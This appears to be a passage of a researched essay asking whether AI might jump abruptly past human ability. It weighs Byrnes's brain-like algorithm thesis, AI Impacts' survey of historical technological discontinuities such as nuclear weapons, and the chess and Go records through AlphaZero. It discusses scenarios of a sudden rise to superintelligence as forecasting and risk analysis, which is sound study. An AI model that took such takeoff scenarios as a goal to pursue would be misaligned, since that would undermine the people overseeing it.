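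*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by Gwern, suggests that brains and LLMs may differ mainly in how they are trained. Gwern proposes training an extremely large network on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, adjusting its weights in very large steps. The network would perform poorly until near the end of training and then generalise as people do. The idea is speculative, but if it worked, it would produce the late, sudden rise that Byrnes expects, and it would not require an undiscovered algorithm.

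### Why people need less data

Deep learning needs far more data than the brain does, which is odd if it already matches the brain's algorithm. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading LLM trains on tens of trillions of tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay partly about Byrnes, argues that most of this difference disappears in a fair comparison. The child also sees, hears and touches things, which may provide as much data as the LLM's text. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how the physical world behaves.

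The essay describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), which found that much of people's usual speed at a simple video game came from what they already knew. They altered the game to hide the cues that people normally rely on. Different versions turned objects into uniform blocks, disguised the ladders or rotated the screen. When the main visual cues were masked together, the time players needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many players resorted to memorising moves.

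Another explanation is size. The brain has about fifteen times as many connections as the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, one of the largest models, and larger networks need less data. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 shows how much this could help. It relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters *N* and its training tokens *D*:

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

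*E*, *A* and *B* are constants. When developers divide their computation optimally between size and data, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow 1.82-fold before the error returned to its old level. The model could therefore reach that error with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. One commenter, drawing on an argument by Dwarkesh Patel, makes the same point with a rounder figure of ten, and contrasts it with estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient. Greater size alone can't close a gap that large. The rest has to come from earlier experience, inborn knowledge or a better algorithm.

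In the comments, Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that earlier experience is most of the answer. By his rough estimate, vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, yet people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else. He adds that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in thirty hours, even after training on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books. If one could, self-driving car companies would have used it.

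The essay's author agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing but doesn't expect them to be exotic. One candidate is model-based learning, in which a system learns to predict its environment and then practises inside its own predictions. EfficientZero V2, which works this way, scored above the human baseline on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, though it did badly at some games that need long exploration. The author gives 60% odds that a much larger version, with perhaps two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person.

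Such methods need less data largely because they do more computation on each piece. If the missing ideas are of this kind, Byrnes is right that today's algorithms lack something but wrong in his estimate about the graphics card. He replies that he bases the estimate mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs, not on how little data it needs. The dispute affects who could make the breakthrough, since most small groups could not run a method that needed a data centre. It matters less for overshoot, because the large companies already have data centres.

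### Would somebody have found it already?

AI Impacts calls the general form of Byrnes's argument "one algorithm". The argument is that people may discover a simple technology in a single step, and that this step may be huge if the technology is also valuable. AI Impacts finds this weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. It would change its mind given strong evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes's argument from the brain provides some support for the first claim but none for the second.

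A related objection, which Byrnes associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs seldom arrive many years later than they could have, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo bat", a reshaped baseball bat that became famous in 2025. He also cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, where confusion lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework.

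The examples show that people can overlook simple ideas, but most of the examples come from fields where few people were looking. No industry, for instance, was spending billions of dollars a year to find a better suitcase. Causal inference is a closer parallel to AI because many able people had worked on it, but Pearl's framework did not suddenly make anyone much more capable.

Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, but he suggested that it might have an elegant proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had found by working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem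 in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The example no longer supports Byrnes's argument much because the first proof found is enormous, though a short one may still exist.

A better defence of Byrnes's view is that the search has been narrow. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize for progress towards AGI, has said that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this as a criticism of the industry's focus on LLMs. If most of the money goes into one kind of system, the failure to find a different kind is weak evidence that none exists. But Byrnes notes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. His algorithm therefore has to be very hard to discover and very easy to perfect once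 it has begun to work. That combination is possible, but there are few examples of it in the history of technology.

Byrnes defends the second half of that combination in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and the correct choice of settings for it, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved training efficiency less than tenfold. Many people believe instead that a long series of algorithmic advances has reduced the computation needed by several orders of magnitude. Byrnes attributes much of the other progress to better training data and optimization for particular hardware. A brain-like system would not depend on curated human data, so it would have less of this work ahead of it. Byrnes calls the comparison weak evidence and says he has no experience training LLMs.

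### Will LLMs get there first?

If LLMs reach superintelligence before anyone finds Byrnes's algorithm, his scenario no longer matters much. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says they never will, even if developers add images, reinforcement learning or tools, but he doesn't argue for this there. On 4 December 2026, he wrote in *My AGI safety research* that he still thinks the brain's algorithm is different from LLMs and more powerful.

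One of his premises is that the power of LLMs comes almost entirely from imitation and is naturally limited to existing human knowledge. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against this premise, because nobody had written down a proof for Claude to imitate.

The proof doesn't settle the larger question, because mathematics has unusually reliable checkers and Claude worked with a mathematician. Building a company has no such checker, so Byrnes could be wrong about the ceiling but still right that LLMs lack something essential.

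Better LLMs would also change what his breakthrough looked like. A new method counts as impressive only when it does something that LLMs can't, so the better LLMs get, the more capable the new method must be to impress anyone. By that point it might already be close to superintelligence, which would make the final stretch even shorter. But the world would by then have very capable AI of the older kind, so the jump from the best existing system to the new one would be smaller.

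### Others who want a different paradigm

Many researchers agree with Byrnes that AGI requires something other than LLMs, but fewer of them expect a jump. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be an LLM, according to Astral Codex Ten. He has wagered $1.03 billion on LLMs being fundamentally wrong, according to the blog post *Beyond scaling: the five paradigms reshaping AI architecture in 2026*. He does not expect overshoot. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he dismissed the idea that somebody will discover the secret of AGI and switch it on, and said progress would be gradual.

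Chollet also separates the two claims. He designed the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and he thinks LLMs have drawn effort away from the ideas that AGI requires. But in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings and on accumulated culture, so a better brain alone would not lead to runaway progress. He was mainly attacking recursive self-improvement, but his argument applies equally to a better algorithm that people discover.

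Rich Sutton objects that LLMs learn from human text, and wants agents that learn continually from their own experience. Byrnes makes a similar criticism, but Sutton's view doesn't imply Byrnes's timetable, because learning from the physical world takes time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, answered "probably so" to the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* and expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Neither position implies that the first system of the new kind would be superhuman.

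Ilya Sutskever's view is closer to Byrnes's. In his November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guessed that a system that could learn as well as a person, and become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. He compared it to a brilliant, eager teenager who would still have to learn each job. Byrnes similarly describes a superintelligence that may know nothing about a subject at first but surpass the world's experts after a day of study. The main difference is that Sutskever imagines the system doing much of its learning after release, as it does real work, while Byrnes thinks superintelligence may arrive before its developers have released anything.

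In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how soon a new paradigm might come using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives a wait that has already lasted *T* years an even chance of lasting at least *T* more. The chance that it ends within *t* years is *t*/(*t* + *T*). The transformer appeared nine years ago, so by this rule an equally important advance has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within about sixteen. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years for his own paradigm, which roughly agrees with Alexander's estimates, but Byrnes expects the new paradigm to break the existing trend and Alexander doesn't.

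## Which past advances jumped far beyond what came before?

Technologies sometimes break with their past trends, as Byrnes expects AI to do. People who expect a leap in AI usually cite nuclear weapons or the evolution of humans from apes. Nuclear weapons are the clearer case because people have measured the jump.

### Nuclear weapons

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". In London, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany, read about the speech. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he thought of a possible way to do it the same day at a street crossing. Neutrons have no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus does not repel them. Szilard imagined an element whose atoms split when a neutron hits them and release two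 more neutrons. Those two would split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons. A large enough lump of the element would keep reacting on its own.

Szilard did not know of any such element. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, a site about the history of nuclear weapons, the patent he applied for in 1934 was rather confused. One of its chain reactions needed a particle nobody had yet observed, and another would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. Physicists therefore had good reason to ignore him at the time.

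In late 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split after absorbing neutrons, and Leo Szilard saw at once that this could make a nuclear chain reaction possible. Enrico Fermi, one of the world's leading nuclear physicists, called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the odds at 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* from If Anyone Builds It. Fermi's team started the first one on 2 December 1942. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month.

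Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, from early gunpowder to the best chemical explosives, this rating rose from around 0.5 to around 2. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes and released as much energy as 21,000 tonnes of TNT, so its rating was about 4,500, even counting the weight of the casing.

Grace (2015) counted fewer than two doublings in the power of explosives in the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons, and more than eleven at once when they arrived. At two doublings per 1,100 years, eleven doublings would take about 6,000 years. A fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other ways of estimating the earlier trend give more than 3,000 years.

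Nuclear weapons were such a large jump because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. By Nuclear Secrecy Blog's figures, splitting one uranium atom releases tens of millions of times as much energy as burning one molecule of TNT. So even a heavy, inefficient first bomb could be thousands of times better than any chemical explosive. By 1960, the best weapons had reached 5 million times the power of TNT, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015).

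Grace also points out that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often have a different jump in mind, in which a pile of uranium goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds more. That jump fits recursive self-improvement, where each step feeds the next. The energy gap is a better analogy for a human-made breakthrough, because people found a mechanism with much higher limits than the old one. Nobody knows whether today's learning algorithms are like TNT, with something far more powerful still to be found.

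Nuclear weapons were a much less impressive advance in cost. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946 an extra bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars. Dividing the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, among the nine bombs that existed by then raises the figure to about $111,000. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sudden saving. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay, estimates that nuclear weapons could compete with firebombing on cost during the war and were about ten times cheaper by 1950.

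AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for this difference. People search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most and usually find many small ones, so progress on those measures tends to be smooth. Armies cared about explosive power per kilogram, but they cared more about cost-effectiveness. If AI is similar, a particular ability might jump while the cost of doing a given piece of work falls steadily.

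The bomb also took much longer than the few weeks that the imaginary laboratory at the start of this subject needed to turn a new idea into superhuman AI. The first test came twelve years after Szilard's idea and more than six years after the discovery of fission. Physicists published freely for part of that time. The Manhattan Project cost $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars, and about 90% of that went on building factories and producing nuclear material. But AI companies already have data centres, their equivalent of the factories, so a new learning method that worked in them could skip this slow and expensive part.

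Nuclear weapons are also a counterexample to the idea that developers always approach a valuable threshold gradually. The United States tried to build a bomb almost as soon as its government realised one was feasible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* infers from this that bombs were already worth building before anyone knew how. In the decades before 1938, no amount of spending on better chemical explosives would have produced even a weak nuclear one. AI might be in the same position if what it lacks is an idea, although far more people are looking for that idea now than were looking for nuclear energy in the early 1930s.

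### A search for other jumps

AI Impacts spent several years looking for other examples, and Grace (2020) summarised the results in *Discontinuous progress in history*. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made such a jump by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of graphs with sudden rises. They then looked for historical data and ended up with 37 trends, or 38 by some of the project's own counts. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

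The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the old record

In 1931, the George Washington Bridge beat the record span for a suspension bridge by a little over 500 metres (Korzekwa, 2020). Between 1826 and 1929, the record had risen from 176 metres to 564, or about 3.8 metres a year. At that rate, the 1931 increase would have taken about 132 years. It took two, so the bridge was about 130 years ahead of the previous trend.

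AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least a hundred years of progress and moderate if it equals ten to a hundred. Many of the trends were noisy or short, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear break with what came before. Ten events produced clear large jumps, and another five produced clear moderate ones. Another 48 events departed from the best guess at the trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too uncertain for this to be very surprising.

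The sizes below come mainly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), and the explanations mostly from Grace.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Egypt began to build colossal stone monuments |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
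| *SS Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A better cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 | Germany gave up accuracy and payload for range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 | Aircraft could at last fly far enough |
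| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | About 130 | A new theory of bridge design and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | About 7,000 | A new source of energy |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 | A missile must fly very fast to go that far |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 | A new class of material |

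Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor came soon after a surprising discovery in basic science. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were extreme designs that earlier engineers might have been able to build but had little reason to. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years.

The first nonstop transatlantic flight is more relevant to AI. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and aircraft kept getting faster for another sixteen years before one could cross the ocean nonstop. By then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so the first nonstop flight raised the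 record speed for crossing the Atlantic about fourfold at once.

This resembles the argument that AI lacks one ingredient, and that much of its progress will stay hidden until that ingredient arrives. The precedent shows that such jumps happen and that they can come from steady progress in two areas, without a breakthrough at the time of the jump.

Many famous inventions produced no clear jump. AI Impacts found that penicillin did not put US syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of their trend, partly because an earlier drug already worked. The printing press seems to have changed the rate of progress more than the level. The doubling time of Western European book production fell from 104 years to 43. Sharp changes in the rate of progress occurred in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick observation, but if it holds generally,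 a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

### The telegraph and the superconductor

Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. The first transatlantic cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria. At that rate, a 25-word message would take about four hours. Ships had improved so slowly that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts the cable as a jump of 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate.

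The cable was much less impressive on other measures. A message of 1,400 words would have taken nearly ten days to send, so a ship was faster for anything longer. The cable also failed within weeks. One engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the signal, which ruined the insulation after about 400 messages, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). There was no lasting connection until 1866.

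Telegraphs already worked on land, so the jump came from extending an existing technology across the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) covers a broader measure, the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance it carries it. Between 1840 and 2015, this measure never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. The telegraph was therefore one of the largest leaps in history for sending a short message across the Atlantic, but part of a smooth curve for communication in general.

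Superconductors are materials that carry electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first in 1911, at 4.2 kelvin (4.2 degrees above absolute zero). The record then rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and many physicists thought that theory ruled out anything much above 30. In 1986, researchers found superconductivity at 35 kelvin in a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material, but this was only 26 years ahead of the trend. A related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 kelvin the next year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts this 58-kelvin gain as a jump of 140 years, about how long it would have taken at the old rate.

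The jump came from a new family of materials with much higher limits than the old one. Progress within that family was fast at first, but the record at ordinary pressure reached about 133 kelvin in 1993 and stayed there for more than thirty years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) reported 151 kelvin. The researchers squeezed a related material to very high pressure and released it so quickly that the atoms could not return to their normal arrangement. The result is unstable and lasts about three days at 77 kelvin, according to *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026).

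The average gain since 1993 is about 0.55 kelvin a year, not much faster than before 1986. A new paradigm in AI could likewise bring a burst of progress and then a plateau. The history of superconductors gives no reason to think that plateau would have to be near human level or far above it.

### How often do jumps like these happen?

Grace reports that 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar trends, because its researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

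*A prior for technological discontinuities*, an online essay, tries to avoid this bias by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged, mostly from reading Wikipedia articles, that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps looked big. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter tests, then 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, had a large, clear jump at some point. An AI Impacts researcher replied that AI Impacts had found large, clear jumps in three of the eight technologies that both projects covered, which is close to the assumed third. But some entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies, so the rate for a single technology is probably lower.

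These figures are the chance that a technology ever jumps. AI Impacts also calculated a yearly rate, which averaged about 0.1% per trend. At that rate, a trend has about a 1% chance of a large, clear jump in a given decade.

The share of all progress that came from jumps is a better guide to the chance of overshoot than the yearly rate of jumps. AI has to pass human level at some point to become superintelligent, and the question is whether it does so in a jump or through ordinary progress. Across AI Impacts' trends, jumps made up an average of 14% of progress. If human level were a randomly chosen point on a typical one of these trends, there would be about a 14% chance that a large jump carried the technology past it. That is much less negligible than the rate of 0.1% a year suggests, though the biased sample probably makes it too high for technology in general, and a jump past human level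 might end only slightly above it.

All these figures depend on the choice of measure. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years in measures of a product's individual features, such as the size of a ship, and only 0.7 in all other measures. The figures also depend on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one extends the収 accelerating growth of earlier warships.

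A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* thinks searching for past discontinuities is nearly useless for judging risks from AI, because anyone who looks hard enough can find a measure that rose smoothly. He suggests asking how an advance looked to the people it affected. European ships may have improved gradually, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. This is a fair objection to using smooth trends as reassurance, but a weaker one to using them to estimate overshoot, which concerns the order in which AI systems appear rather than how surprised people are.

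Measuring a jump in years of progress also makes it look small in a field that moves as fast as AI, so a hundred years may be far too strict a standard. The essay raised its estimate for AI to about a 30% chance of a large, clear jump, at about 2% a year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. This estimate was a forecaster's judgement, made without a formal method. The essay added that the historical rates might apply only while humans do the research.

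### Jumping past a human benchmark

All ten events in the table beat an earlier record, but none took a machine from below human ability to far above it. Before these advances, explosives, ships and guns could already do things that no unaided person could, so we can learn little from their history about how quickly a technology passes through the range of human ability.

Whether a jump takes AI past human level depends on its starting point as well as its size. Suppose an AI system does a job at a thousandth of the human rate. A hundredfold improvement would be remarkable by historical standards, but would leave the system at a tenth of the human rate. A system that started at half the human rate would need only a tenfold improvement to reach five times the human rate.

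Superconductors offer a rare example of a jump past a fixed benchmark. Liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant, boils at 77 kelvin. In 1986 the best superconductor worked only at temperatures far below that, but in 1987 the best one worked at up to 16 kelvin above it. Any intermediate steps were too brief to matter. But temperature is a single number, while superintelligence involves many different abilities. The first telegraph cable was better than ships for short messages but worse for long ones, and a new kind of AI could be just as uneven.

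Whether a jump counts as an overshoot can also depend on the benchmark. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* compares the Hiroshima bomb with the air raids on Tokyo, in which hundreds of bombers dropped thousands of tons of conventional bombs. The nuclear bomb was thousands of times more powerful than any other single bomb, but it did only about as much damage as the whole fleet. AI might similarly jump past every individual expert and still fall short of the higher standard that Genewein and colleagues set.

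*From AGI to Superintelligence* uses the example of nuclear weapons to argue that AI will not stop at human level. Seven years after Hiroshima, the hydrogen bomb was about a thousand times more powerful than the bomb dropped there, and one such bomb exceeded all the explosives of the Second World War. This shows that a technology can keep improving after a jump. However, the hydrogen bomb used a different nuclear reaction and took years of further work, so it is a precedent for two large advances in quick succession, not for a single advance that produces the whole gain.

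### From apes to humans

Human evolution is a closer precedent in one way, because it concerns intelligence itself. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only roughly six or seven million years ago, while animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in structure. Yet human technology, which has taken people to the Moon, is far more advanced than the stones chimpanzees use to crack nuts.

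Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity, treats human evolution as evidence that progress can be sudden. As Astral Codex Ten explains his view, evolution kept producing slightly cleverer animals, with better memories or more instincts but the same kinds of limits. Then a fairly small further change produced humans, who had new kinds of abilities. On this view, a small change to an algorithm might have a similar effect.

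AI Impacts replies that natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, not animals that do science, and it is unclear that early humans were dramatically better at surviving and reproducing than other apes. Their descendants' talent for physics was a side effect. A sudden gain in an ability that nobody is trying to improve is not very surprising, whereas AI companies constantly test their systems on mathematics, programming and research. AI Impacts infers that a designer who aimed directly at human achievements could probably make a humanlike but somewhat less capable mind with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

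That reply is strong if partial progress towards human abilities shows up on the tests companies use. Byrnes would deny that it does, since he expects an incomplete version of the brain's algorithm to do nothing beyond what LLMs already do. The comparison with apes can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't show how evolution would have gone if science had been the goal.

Culture probably accounts for much of the difference in achievement. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Before that, people with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering. This fits AI Impacts' emphasis on group intelligence.

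But culture cannot be the whole explanation. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn to read or do algebra, so human biology must at least provide the ability to take part in human culture. A small biological change may have been the threshold that let each generation build on the last, starting a slow takeoff whose full effect took hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

AI would not have to repeat the slow accumulation of knowledge, because a new system could start with what people have already written down. That makes a rapid rise to human level and somewhat beyond easier to imagine than evolution's timetable suggests. But today's AI already has some of the benefit of culture, so the remaining gain could be smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer.

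The jump from apes to humans also looks more abrupt than it was because the species in between have died out. One of them, *Homo erectus*, had a brain roughly twice the size of a chimpanzee's and made stone hand axes for more than a million years. AI Impacts would take this precedent more seriously if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes at mental tasks that evolution had plausibly been selecting for, and if this explained human success better than the sharing of knowledge does. Even then, the comparison would show only that a small change can produce human intelligence, not how much further the next small change could go.

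## Has AI overshot human performance before?

AI has already passed the best human players of chess and Go, and the records of its progress are far better than those of human evolution. They show how long AI spent within the range of human ability at each task. That time would be close to zero if AI had overshot people, but in most measured tasks it was decades.

### Half a century of chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player whose rating is *D* points higher than an opponent's is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Beginners rate around 800. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014.

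AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of AI's crossing of the human range to 1957, when a program played at about beginner level. Sources for such early ratings are poor. But that program was apparently one of the first that could play a complete game, so computers probably didn't spend decades below the level of a human beginner.

According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. IBM then upgraded the machine heavily, and Deep Blue won a rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Six games are weak evidence of who is stronger, though many people date superhuman chess from that match. AI Impacts prefers 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2,902 and Kasparov, the top-rated human, had 2,851. By AI Impacts' dates, computers took 49 years to cross the range of human skill.

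Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they reached the top of the human range. Their best rating rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and by about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when it stood at 3,558. Rybka's rating lead over Kasparov implied an expected score of 57% against him, and the 2020 program's lead over Carlsen's best rating implied 98%. These comparisons are rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

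AISafety.info points out that AI took only years to go from matching the best chess and Go players to being far stronger. In chess, however, AI had already been improving at nearly the same speed for half a century.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in computer chess ratings worth ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest was worth four years, in 2008 (elsewhere, AI Impacts says a bit over five years, in 2007). A much better version of the chess program Rybka appeared then, but the organisation that keeps the ratings also began using faster computers, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. If the new hardware explains that gain, better software contributed only one to three years' worth of progress. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the past decade's gains in chess to computing power and the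 rest to better algorithms.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go programs remained much weaker than the best players for longer than chess programs did. A chess programmer can write useful rules for judging a position, starting with the value of each side's pieces. *Learning to Play* (2026), a reinforcement learning textbook, describes Go as so subtle that no scientist found similar rules that worked. Go programs needed another way to judge positions.

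DeepMind made a breakthrough in Go with AlphaGo. Its neural networks learned from human games to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a search program used their output to look ahead. DeepMind rated the best commercial Go programs of 2015 at about 1,900, the level of a strong amateur, and AlphaGo at about 3,140. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional rated about 2,900, by five games to none.

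A lead of more than 1,200 Elo points gives the weaker player less than one chance in a thousand of winning. Go came closer to an overshoot than any other board game, but AlphaGo was still in the human range when it beat Fan Hui. After five more months of work, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Another version won 60 online games in a row against top professionals around the new year of 2017.

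Computers took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman at Go, according to AI Impacts (2020). They were below professional level for nearly all of that time. Once researchers had the missing ingredient, AI went from strong amateur to better than any human in about a year. This supports the idea that one missing piece can hold a system back and that adding it can lead to a lot of progress, although the progress in Go was still slow enough for people to watch it happen.

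### How AlphaZero taught itself

In October 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a more general form of the method, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

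Given a position, AlphaZero's neural network produces a probability *p* for each legal move and a number *v* between −1 and 1, its estimate of the final result. The network's parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried much. The search gives each move a new probability, *π*, based on how often it explored that move. The program uses these probabilities to choose a move, and plays both sides this way until the game ends. The rules determine the result, *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

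Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term, summed over the legal moves, penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. The last term keeps the parameters *θ* from growing too large.

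Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10%, and the search, after examining the positions that follow, gives it 60%. Training moves the network's probability towards 60%. The next search starts from a better guess, so it can look further ahead and find even better moves. This loop doesn't depend on human play. The program plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate.

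Silver and colleagues tested the trained systems in 100-game matches with one minute per move. The rating gaps below follow from the match scores.

| Game | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 28, 72, 0 | About 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 90, 2, 8 | About 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60, 0, 40 | About 70 |

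AlphaZero did this with much less searching. In chess it examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Its advantage came from being better at picking which positions to examine.

### Four hours or sixty years?

In chess, AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, so it must have crossed the whole human range in less time than that. In shogi it overtook Elmo in less than two hours, and in Go it took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Training was this fast because DeepMind used a huge amount of hardware, including 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the games. One such chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many games as all 5,000 did in four hours.

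Any system that learns from nothing and ends up superhuman passes through the human range during training, so whether it overshot human performance depends on what the best earlier system could do. By that measure, AlphaZero did not overshoot in chess or Go. When it appeared, chess programs had been ahead of people for eleven years on AI Impacts' dates, and sixty years had passed since the beginner-level program of 1957. In Go, it arrived 21 months after Lee Sedol's defeat.

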